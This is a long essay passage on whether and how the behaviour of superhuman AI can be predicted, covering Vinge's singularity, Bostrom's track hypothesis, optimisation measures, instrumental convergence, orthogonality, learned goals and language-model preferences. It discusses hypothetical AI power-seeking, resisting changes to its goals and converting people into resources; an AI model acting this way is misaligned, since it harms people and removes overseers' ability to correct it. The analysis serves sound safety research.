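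By the formula, Stockfish 16, rated 3544, would score about 0.986 per game against a human rated 2800. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. A single rating also leaves out much about a player. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story, "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect", in which a character describes a difference in Elo ratings as a summary of many small differences in skill, most of them in roughly the same direction. The lower-rated player may still be better in some kinds of position.

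A new player has no record of past games, but Deep Blue's programmers still had good reason to expect it to try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and which positions it scored highly. How well it would do against Kasparov was harder to predict, and people found out by watching the games.

### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

One of Yudkowsky's readers thought it was nothing special to be able to predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it, because the same is true of coins, which aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 100 tosses the number of heads will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

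This forecast follows from the probabilities of the individual steps. Anyone who knows that each toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, and that the tosses are independent, can calculate the 96% without knowing anything else about the coin. If you do the same calculation with your probabilities for Deep Blue's moves, you get the forecast for RandomBlue, which is wrong for Deep Blue.

A pinball machine is like the coin in this respect. Another reader suggested a simpler machine, a set of tubes with junctions where the ball falls left or right at random. If you know the odds at every junction, you can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. But you could have odds for each of Kasparov's choices and still not know who would win, unless you also knew he was trying to win.

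The comparison suggests testing whether your forecast of the result changes when you replace the thing you are predicting with a random device that takes each step with the probabilities you would have given it. The forecast stays the same for a coin, reverses for Deep Blue, and drops from 99.9% to 50% for the informed agent in the ten-option example.

A chess player who moves completely at random fails the test. As a third reader pointed out, you can't foresee his moves any more than you can a brilliant player's, but you can foresee that you will beat him, and the more his moves surprise you, the surer you become. Because he already moves at random, replacing him with a random device wouldn't change your forecast, which follows from the probabilities of his moves.

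A thermostat passes the test. Suppose you can't see the weather and think there is a 40% chance that the heating will be on in any given minute. If a switch turned the heating on at random in 40% of minutes, the room would be too cold on a frosty night and too warm on a mild one, so you would no longer expect a steady 20°C. The test therefore detects actions that depend, in a way that favours one result, on something the observer can't see or can't work out, which doesn't require intelligence. A thermostat's actions depend on one temperature reading, while Kasparov's depend on many facts about the position.

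### How narrow is the target?

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how far an agent's result differs from what chance would have produced. First rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's goal. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total number of outcomes. A small fraction means that the agent has hit a narrow target. To express this in bits, take the base-2 logarithm of the fraction turned upside down:

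optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews such measures and gives a simple example. If an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least as good as the one it achieved. Since log₂ 4 is 2, the agent has exerted two bits of optimisation power. Each further bit halves this fraction, so a fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

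If some outcomes were more likely than others to begin with, the fraction becomes the probability of a result this good with no agent at work. For the drive to the airport, the comparison could be a driver who turns at random. If he had three choices at each of ten junctions, he could take 59,049 routes, and if only one of them led to the airport, getting there would be worth about 16 bits.

In the ten-option example, reaching A counts as one bit of optimisation power, since a random choice gets there half the time. It also counts as one bit with only three options, although the informed agent is then much less certain to succeed. Optimisation power therefore measures how hard the result would be to reach by luck. An observer who wants to know how likely the agent is to reach it needs a separate estimate.

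One reader of the 2023 review objected that the measure doesn't account for how hard the agent had to work. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, even though both are equally easy to press. The agent seems to get credit for having such a convenient button.

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, has a different worry, about the random driver. The passenger expects the car to reach the airport whichever way it turns, so his real beliefs don't include a random driver. To imagine one, he has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport but keep the rest of his beliefs. That is easy enough for a car journey, but Demski doubts there is a clear general way to do it.

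Yudkowsky treats the measure as relative to what the observer knows. If a coin always comes up heads, he sees no need to suppose that it *wants* to, because "it always comes up heads" already predicts every flip. Attributing a goal is useful when the observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps leading to it. By the same standard, a mind like Dennett's particle-tracking Martian might not need to attribute goals to people.

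### When the observer catches up

In 2022 Demski introduced the term "Vingean agency" for the kind of agency that someone sees in a more capable agent. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything Bob knows and perhaps more. Bob can't work out what Alice will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He also doesn't need a separate account of her beliefs. If Alice is looking for cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left.

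If Bob becomes smarter than Alice, her Vingean agency disappears, because he can now predict her turns and work out the result from them. The same happens in the ten-option example when the observer learns which options lead to A. Suppose only the fourth and seventh do. He gives each a 1/2 chance and the others none. A random device drawing from those probabilities reaches A every time, as the agent does, so his forecast of the result now follows from his forecast of the choice.

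One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* imagined a player that draws its moves at random from Kasparov's own probabilities for what he would do in each position. Unlike RYK, which draws from Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves, this player would presumably crush Yudkowsky, and the reader wondered whether Kasparov himself could beat it. A random copy loses less strength when it draws on a better observer's probabilities, and a player who had solved chess could be replaced by a copy using their own probabilities with no loss.

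Demski thinks this spectrum helps explain why some formal theories miss what is striking about agents. Theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, we can describe it as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result. To apply such a theorem, the theorist must already know all of the agent's choices, including those it would make in situations that never arise, so the choices hold no surprises for the theorist to explain.

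A reader replied that the same could be said of any useful abstraction. We can explain that a helium balloon rises because helium is less dense than air. Someone who could track every molecule wouldn't need the idea of density, but the balloon would still be less dense than the air around it. This reply seems right but incomplete, because Vingean agency was defined by what Bob can't work out, and density doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

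Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. This definition doesn't mention the observer's ignorance. Flint looks at whether the system still reaches the target states after a disturbance, rather than at how improbable the final state is, as Yudkowsky does.

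One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If someone interrupts the program and changes the guess to 3, it works back down to the same answer. Anyone with a calculator can predict every step, such as the first, from 1 to 1.004, so the program has no Vingean agency for that person, but it is still an optimising system. A guess of −1 is outside the basin, and from there the program settles on *minus* the square root of two.

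A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimising system by this definition, though a weak one. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" and says that most definitions include them, even though people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint answers that optimisation is a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the valley with the robot can recover from many more kinds of disturbance. Similarly, if you took one of Kasparov's pawns off the board in the middle of a game against a novice, he would almost certainly still win, and a spectator could learn a lot about his ability from that without understanding any of his moves.

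Flint also asks how easily the target can be changed. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball somewhere else and overcome obstacles on the way there. Without the robot, you would have to reshape the valley to send the ball to a different place.

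## Are goals the only thing that could be predicted after superhuman intelligence?

Anyone who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can predict how the game will end, even if its moves are surprising. The third step of the argument from prediction to control makes the stronger claim that the goals of superhuman agents are the *only* predictable feature of a world they run. No number of successful forecasts from known goals could establish this, because it requires everything else in that world to be unpredictable, including its physics, its trade and the means its agents use.

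Vinge described a wall across the future that would keep people from knowing anything about the world after the singularity. If the wall were real and known goals were an exception to it, they would be the only exception. But in 1998, several people who took Vinge seriously told him they doubted the wall existed, and he came to partly agree with them.

### Bostrom's tracks

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had noticed conversations about the singularity wandered so much that nobody examined any one idea for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were mostly enthusiasts for radical technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the exchange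 in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, complained that people used "singularity" for at least three separate ideas, which he called Verticality (a near-vertical rise in the pace of technology), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thought the first two could be true without the third.

Bostrom considered Unpredictability a very strong claim, because it says that people know little about the world after the singularity and also that they can't find out more. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since he couldn't anticipate what any present action would lead to. This shows what the claim costs, but a claim can be discouraging and true. A sailor in fog may badly want to know where the rocks are and have no way of finding out. Bostrom therefore needed a forecast that would work, and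 he offered one based on values:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so people should be able to influence what values they have.
2. Advanced technology will give the superintelligences great power to make the world conform to those values.
3. So their values will determine what the world looks like.
4. So one could argue that, to predict the world after the singularity, we need only work out what values the makers will have.

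He turned this into what he called the *track hypothesis*. It starts with the plausible values, meaning those that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an end state that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. For pleasure, the end state is a universe arranged to contain the most pleasure. Bostrom called these end states attractors, and predicted that the world would probably settle into one of them as matter throughout the colonised region was rearranged to suit it. The "tracks" are courses of development that, once begun, lead to one attractor and nowhere else.

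The forecast is a short list of possible futures with a probability for each. An observer who gives one value a 60% chance of prevailing and another 40% gives those same probabilities to their respective attractors. The observer may still have little idea what either attractor would look like because, as Bostrom conceded, it could be hard to compute which physical structure best serves a known value.

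Bostrom allowed that the makers of a superintelligence might make a serious mistake and give it values they never intended. He saw nothing implausible about one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. He also assumed that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values.

The hypothesis also assumes that a single value prevails. If two superintelligences of equal power wanted different things, they might divide the available matter or settle on a compromise, and the world would end up in neither attractor. The hypothesis further assumes that the prevailing value always favours more of something. An agent that wanted one very good park bench could build it and leave the rest of the universe alone, and we could then predict almost nothing about the rest from the agent's value.

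### Who says "only"?

In the fourth step of his argument, Bostrom claimed that knowing the makers' values would be enough for prediction, but he didn't claim that nothing else would help. In the same comment, he made two forecasts that require no knowledge of anyone's values, one about expansion into space and one about competition.

*Event horizon thesis*, an entry on LessWrong, a website for essays about reasoning and AI, comes closer to step 3. It gives the familiar argument that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would also be superintelligent, but says this "does not rule out all predictions". For example, if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them. The entry introduces this example with "in particular", so it presents known goals as one case among others. It adds that the predictions involved in Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's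 name for AI designed to be benevolent, tend to be of this kind.

Yudkowsky stresses the importance of goals in his own writing on the subject. The stated aim of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was to describe the design that a benevolent AI would need, and to analyse how AI psychology would differ from human psychology and how far designers could decide the differences. That project requires designers to be able to influence an AI's goals, but it doesn't require everything else about the AI to be unforeseeable.

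LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk. In it, someone reasons that a superintelligence could build city-sized cheesecakes and concludes that the future will be full of them. Yudkowsky objects that this infers what will happen from what the agent could do, without considering its motive. He is right that the forecast fails without a motive, but it would also fail without the capability, and neither point bears on other kinds of forecasts.

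Yudkowsky's position in 1998 was more extreme than any of this, but it still wasn't step 3. In his comment for Hanson's exchange, he argued that our ordinary expectations ultimately rest on evolution, large-scale physics or game theory, and that none of these would survive the singularity. His answer to what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He made no exception for goals. He thought programming an AI with arbitrary goals was a terrible idea, and expected superintelligences to work out for themselves what was truly good.

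A sentence in Mind Matters (2019), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, comes close to the strong version. It says that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and AlphaZero didn't know what their systems would decide on each turn, and that "all they could predict" was that the system would try to win. Taken literally, this is false, since Deep Blue's programmers also knew that it would make legal moves and stay within its time limit. The sentence is also only about what programmers knew about a game, a much narrower question than what anyone could know about a world.

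None of these writers argues for step 3 as it stands. It seems a reader could reach it by combining Vinge's wall with Yudkowsky's chess example. It is still worth testing because the argument's last step, about control, depends on it.

### What physics rules out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, doubted in his comment that superintelligent AI would come to dominate every area of life that matters to people. He supposed for the sake of argument that it would, and asked what it means to call the future after that "unpredictable". A forecaster only needs to be able to give some futures higher probabilities than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, anyone could say that Clinton was very likely but not certain to beat Dole. On this definition, the future after the singularity is predictable if we can exclude any of the possibilities,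 and Nielsen thought the laws of physics would exclude many.

His first example was the speed of light. According to special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could be used to send messages into the past, which physicists have strong reasons to think impossible. So whatever a superintelligence wants, it will not deliver a cheesecake to the nearest star, about four light years away, in under four years. The same limit means that an agent can reach at most *t* light years away in *t* years, so the volume it can use grows at most with the cube of *t*. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals eventually outgrows any cube, so an agent's use of matter can't keep doubling forever, whether every ten years or every thousand.

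Nielsen's second example showed that such limits can remain hidden in existing theories. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved, from facts physicists had known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Nielsen also cited a limit from computer science. A computer could in principle solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, but even instances of modest size would take impossibly long.

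These forecasts hold regardless of what the agent wants, how many agents there are, or how clever they are, as long as the laws in question are right or better laws keep the same limits. Their weakness is that they only rule outcomes out. Nielsen conceded that limits of this sort were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

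In his reply to the commentators, Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal humans could state, and whose success they could measure, might be attainable after the singularity. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable.

### Expansion, competition and selection

Vinge wrote in 1993 that galactic empires had once seemed to belong to the post-human era, and that now even interplanetary ones did. In his first forecast, Bostrom predicted with some confidence that there would be a galactic empire in that era. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, colonisation would extend 50 light years from Earth after a century.

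This forecast is much more specific than Nielsen's limits and needs stronger assumptions. It holds only if travel at such speeds is practical, nobody stops the agent, and distant matter would help the agent get something it wants. An agent that cared only about a single bench might stay where it is, unless it feared that someone from elsewhere would break the bench.

Vinge's explanation for why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations was that they had become too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom saw that this conflicted with his own forecast. A colonisation wave would be hard to miss, so if Bostrom was right, probably none had started near enough and long ago enough to reach us. The lack of any sign fits both explanations, so it does little to decide between them.

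Bostrom's other forecast was for a world in which many independent superintelligences compete. Some of their behaviour should then be predictable from economic rationality. If one of them can make a component for five units of energy, it won't keep buying it for ten, whatever the component is for. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, applied the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which a group that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a less advanced one if each specialises.

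Bostrom suspected that there might not be many competitors. Yudkowsky's comment raised the same doubt, asking whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent at all. The forecast about trade also assumes that no agent is strong enough to take what it wants, because comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade but not whether it is better than theft. LessWrong's entry on instrumental convergence describes an AI that wants only paperclips. Trading with people would get it more paperclips than doing nothing, but it might get more still by turning the people into paperclip-making machinery.

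Hanson had also argued from selection, which can support a forecast about a population even if none of its members is trying to bring the result about. Suppose two lineages of agents start out equal in number, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After 20 years, the first has doubled ten more times than the second and outnumbers it by 1,024 to one. An observer who knew nothing about the agents' goals could predict that most agents would come from a lineage that spread quickly. The observer would have to assume that agents differ in how fast they spread, that their successors inherit the difference, that there is still room to grow, and that nobody can stop the process. Yudkowsky rejected the last assumption and expected superior force to override the outcome of evolution.

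A single dominant agent would undermine forecasts based on competition and selection. But Bostrom's track hypothesis works best in that case, because an observer has only one set of values to consider. Under fierce competition, an observer learns less from any one agent's goal and more from what survival requires.

### Fog instead of a wall

The commentators mainly disagreed with Vinge about whether people after the singularity would be as lost as his goldfish. Hanson wrote in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that this sort of image suggested "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". In his comment for the exchange, he explained why he didn't believe it.

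Vinge's comparison puts creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that those lower down can't understand those much higher up. Hanson thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Goldfish can't understand people because they can't understand anything abstractly. People can, and have built theories of language, logic and computation that apply to many kinds of mind. If understanding the best new minds required new concepts, Hanson saw no reason why someone couldn't explain them to us. He added that groups already understand things that no single member does. He wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only the usual "fog of possibilities".

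The argument is persuasive about understanding, but prediction also takes time. A person can understand in general terms how Deep Blue searches without being able to predict its moves. Hanson's fog is consistent with Vinge's Principle, but it casts doubt on step 3, which depends on the idea that nothing can be known about the general character of more capable minds.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, thought that even the comparison with insects supported some prediction. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it instinctively avoids large animals. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so its crude model is right about the human behaviour that matters to it. Lice and cockroaches do even better. By analogy, people might draw a few simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

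One difficulty Finney didn't mention is that the insects' instincts work because vast numbers of earlier insects with worse instincts died, and people who have never met a superintelligence haven't been through that kind of selection. Even a butterfly that instinctively flees from a net can't tell when a farmer is about to plough up the meadow.

In Vinge's experience, people who heard about the singularity usually doubted that machines could ever match human minds. But the commentators in Hanson's exchange mostly objected to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He reduced his position to what he called its mild form, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

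He said that his intuition still favoured the strong form, but that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He had been impressed by the possibility of a creature whose conscious, deciding part was no deeper than a human's but drew on vastly better unconscious processing. It would seem to us like a person with extraordinary intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine.

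In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson told the mailing list that it was hard to object much to the new wording, then turned to how soon and how fast the change would come. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, repeated the two points nine days later and added that they did not specify or restrict what the post-human world would be like.

"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so many partial forecasts may still be possible. Without the strong form, we can't assume that everything except known goals is unpredictable, and anyone who says only goals can be predicted has to rule out the alternatives one by one.

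### The alien machine

The most discussed alternative is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals pursue similar means. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, they could guess that something intelligent had built it, because the pipes are hard enough to keep their shape and the cables carry energy with little waste. Arbital concludes that we may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals, which contradicts step 3.

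The explorers reason backwards from a machine they can see to the intelligence behind it. Predicting the machine before anyone had built it would be harder. According to LessWrong's entry, nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way to move energy at the limit of technology. The safe forecast is that the aliens would move energy efficiently by some means, which is vaguer than predicting that they would use superconducting cables.

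Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will be motivated to do. The first is to know what goal its designers wanted and to trust that they managed to build it in. The second applies to a digital mind copied from a human brain, which may inherit the original's motives. The third, instrumental convergence, can work even for an observer who knows almost nothing about the agent's final goals. Bostrom argues that some things, such as staying in existence, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea from 2008.

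LessWrong gives a more exact version, in which a feature of plans is convergent if, for most possible goals, the best plan the agent can find has that feature. The best plans for making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible and filling the galaxy with happy people would differ, but all would probably involve moving matter and energy efficiently.

This is compatible with Vinge's Principle because the forecast is about a class of actions. An observer may have no idea how a superintelligence will gather resources, but whether it will ever gather more is a simple enough question for him to make a good guess.

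The thesis doesn't require agents to value the means for their own sake. As LessWrong's entry notes, everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean they enjoy buying tickets. They would stop if they found a better way to travel. The agent does have to recognise that a means would help it. A program won't seek more computing power unless it understands that it runs on computers and would do better with more of them, or unless its training has repeatedly rewarded it for getting more.

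### How much does convergence predict?

The ten-option example shows how such a forecast works and where it can go wrong. Suppose the ten options now lead to ten different results, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most. The agent must first go through one of two doors, with nine options behind the first and one behind the second.

Suppose an agent will pick its favourite of ten options, nine behind the first door and one behind the second, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the favourite. He can predict with 90% confidence that the agent will go through the first door, but he has only a 10% chance of guessing which option it will pick. He can therefore predict part of the agent's behaviour while knowing nothing about its goal except that it has one.

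The 90% depends on his assumption that all ten favourites are equally likely, but real agents don't get their goals at random. If half of all such agents had been trained to want the option behind the second door, the forecast would be right only half the time. The 90% also depends on how he counts the options. If the nine behind the first door are the same room painted in nine colours, and the agent doesn't care about colour, it is choosing between only two results, and the probability falls to 50%.

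In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later, as the first door does. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Resources often do bring more choices, but a forecast based on this depends on the agent's situation and will fail where they don't.

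In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to one of the tendencies that Gallow accepts. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Southan and colleagues reply that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems right about what rationality demands, but it is weaker as a criticism of the forecast. A machine that compares possible futures by its current goal will usually give a low score to futures in which it has stopped pursuing that goal, so it will tend to avoid them whether or not rationality requires it to.

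Bostrom lists exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or delete part of a complicated goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth.

*Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is the most direct test of convergence as a method of prediction. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not predict very much. Predicting that an agent will choose the option that gives it more power requires knowing which option that is, which can depend on the agent's goal. A fortune is more useful than a laboratory to an agent that wants to buy land, but may be less useful to one that wants to cure a disease. Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict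 in an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such power would serve almost any goal.

According to LessWrong's entry, one can refute a claim that some strategy is convergent by describing a different kind of strategy that would serve the agent better. Respect for property fails this test in the paperclip example. The test can refute alarming forecasts as well as comforting ones, since an agent that could get everything it wanted without seizing power would have no instrumental reason to seize it.

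Where convergence holds, it makes goals harder to infer from behaviour. In the two-door example, the observer starts by giving each of the ten results a 10% chance of being the agent's favourite. When the agent goes through the first door, as he predicted, he can rule out only one result and the other nine rise to about 11% each, so he still has almost no idea what the agent wants.

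## How would anyone know what the agent's goal is?

At a chess tournament, observers can assume that both players want to win, because the rules define a win and prize money, ratings and pride give the players reasons to want one. A forecast based on skill relies on this assumption and can fail when it is wrong. Kasparov might have taken a bribe to lose, or he might be playing a six-year-old whom he wants to encourage. In either case, his skill would help him lose convincingly.

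The ten-option example shows what it costs an observer not to know the goal. An observer who knew that the agent wanted result A could give A a 99.9% chance. Suppose instead that he is 70% sure it wants A and 30% sure it wants to avoid A. With *n* options, an agent of either kind fails to get what it wants with probability m = (1/2)^n, so the chance of A is

0.7 × (1 − m) + 0.3 × m = 0.7 − 0.4m

Extra options make *m* smaller, but the chance of A never rises above 70%.

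| Number of options | Chance of A if he is sure the agent wants it | If he is 70% sure | If he is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69.96% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 70.00% | 50% |

An observer who is unsure what a capable agent wants will be about as unsure what it will achieve. If he thinks the agent is equally likely to want either of two outcomes, A or B, knowing how capable it is doesn't help him predict which one will happen. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that it wants A and a 70% chance that it wants B, he should expect A less often from a capable agent than from one that picks between them at random.

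The chance of A also depends on what else the agent might want. If the remaining 30% covers agents that don't care about A, they will reach it by luck half the time, making the total chance about 85%.

Watching the agent once would remove nearly all of this doubt. If it reaches A, the observer can raise his confidence that it wants A from 70% to 99.96%. But he can do this only because he already knows that the agent understands where its options lead and that it wants one of two things. He also learns the agent's goal too late to forecast that choice.

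### Design, inheritance and means

An observer can't work out an agent's goal from its intelligence if Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is right. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis could be true even if a fully *rational* being would see that counting sand is pointless.

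Each of Bostrom's three routes to predicting an agent's motivation relies on a different kind of evidence. Prediction through *design* can work before the agent exists, as long as its builders are competent enough to give it the goal they want and keep that goal stable. The programmers of chess computers meet this condition. Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it is easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, and he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Prediction through design may therefore be most reliable for goals that few people would choose.

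Someone who knew a person could expect a digital copy of that person's brain to want much the same things, even if nobody had written those wants down. This is prediction through *inheritance*. Bostrom advises caution because copying could corrupt the person's values, and so could later changes that make the copy more intelligent.

Bostrom expects forecasts based on instrumental convergence to improve as agents become more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But these forecasts are about an agent's means, not its goal. An agent that wants A and an agent that wants to avoid A both benefit from seeing where the ten options lead, so predicting that the agent will look gives an observer no reason to move from 70%.

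### Circular, unverified or unavailable

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that appealing to an AI's goal avoids the problem of predicting the AI. They discuss goals as *utility functions*, which give higher numbers to outcomes the agent favours more. They consider three views of what such a function is and find a different fault with each.

On one view, an agent's goal is a summary of what the agent does. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. You would then have to know whether an AI tends to hurt people before you could know whether it wants to, so predicting its behavior from its goal would be circular.

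Another view is that the AI learns its utility function in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers think it wants to reach the square. But when they release it into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it learned to value the colour. Both goals would have produced the same behaviour in the maze. The *inner alignment problem* is the problem of making the learned goal match the intended one, and researchers have no agreed solution.

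Engineers might instead write the function directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a hard-wired function would solve the prediction problem, but they call functions of the required kind "a technological fantasy". The most promising AI systems are trained to reduce some measure of error, and we can infer little from that measure about what the finished system will do.

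The charge of circularity seems too strong. Someone who has watched a rabbit eat carrots for a month can predict what it will do with the next one, and people can forecast future games from Elo ratings, which only summarise past ones. The reasoning would be circular only if the function had to summarise everything the agent will ever do, including the behaviour being predicted. Otherwise, the risk is that new circumstances will differ from the old ones, as happened with the robot and the paint. Hard-wired goals also exist, at least in chess, where Deep Blue had one. But most of the AI systems people now build learn their goals, and people can't easily check a learned goal.

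### Three explanations of the same choice

People can't check a learned goal just by watching the agent, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that try to learn what humans want from what humans do, but their reasoning applies to any agent.

An agent can be modeled as two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives a score to each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into a *policy*, π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to work back to R. This is like having to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to 12.

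Take an agent that has two buttons in front of it and always presses the left one. At least three descriptions fit:

| Score for left | Score for right | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the higher score |
| −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lower score |
| 0 | 0 | It presses left whatever the scores are |

So the agent may want to press left, it may hate pressing left and choose badly, or it may want nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same three explanations fit any policy. They also show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Without an assumption about how the agent plans, we can't rule out any goal from its behaviour.

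Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity doesn't identify an agent's goal, although most people would dismiss the agent that hates the left button as absurdly complicated. They measured the complexity of each description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The descriptions of an agent that pursues a goal and an agent that has the opposite goal and plans backwards are about equally long, because they differ by little more than two minus signs. The agent that wants nothing has one of the shortest descriptions of all, because it contains only the policy.

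Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the *right* description of a human being is probably longer than these, because it has to include every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of a person's goals and planning would have to include even this detail. They offer the claim about the right description's length as a conjecture. They prove the rest, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

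Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of a problem for forecasting than it may seem, because all three descriptions imply that the agent will press left. They assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, so he has nothing left to predict. Not knowing the agent's goal matters only if he wants to help the agent get what it wants.

The descriptions predict different behaviour when the planner changes. Suppose engineers improve the agent so that it always picks the action with the highest score. If it wanted to press left, it will keep doing so. If it hated pressing left, it will switch to the right-hand button, and if it wanted nothing, it could press either. Anyone who tries to infer a highly capable future AI's goal from the behaviour of a weaker version has this problem.

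### What an observer can add

People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They suggest finding a minimal set to build into machines, rather than concluding that goals are unknowable.

A common assumption is that an agent takes better options more often than worse ones but makes random mistakes. This rules out the backwards planner, but it can mislead because people make the same mistakes repeatedly. Under this assumption, a man who wants to save money but gambles every Friday would appear to prefer gambling to saving. Such assumptions are also safer to make about people, whose minds resemble our own, than about an AI that may work quite differently.

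The theorem concerns only behaviour, and observers often have other evidence. Deep Blue's programmers could read the code that scored positions. The developers of a trained system can't read its goal in the code, but they know what they rewarded and can look for traces of a goal in its internal activity. Those traces need interpretation, so they can raise or lower an observer's confidence but can't provide certainty.

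The forecaster may not need to know the whole goal, either. To forecast A in the ten-option example, he only needs to know that the agent prefers A to the alternative.

### Do language models have preferences?

These questions are hard to answer in practice for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model to predict text and then train it further to give useful answers, but they don't write a ranking of outcomes into it. The user gives it a task in a written instruction, the *prompt*. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether training has given the model preferences of its own, and whether it will pursue the goal in the prompt.

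Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for preferences that come from training. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first. They then fitted a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ:

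P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

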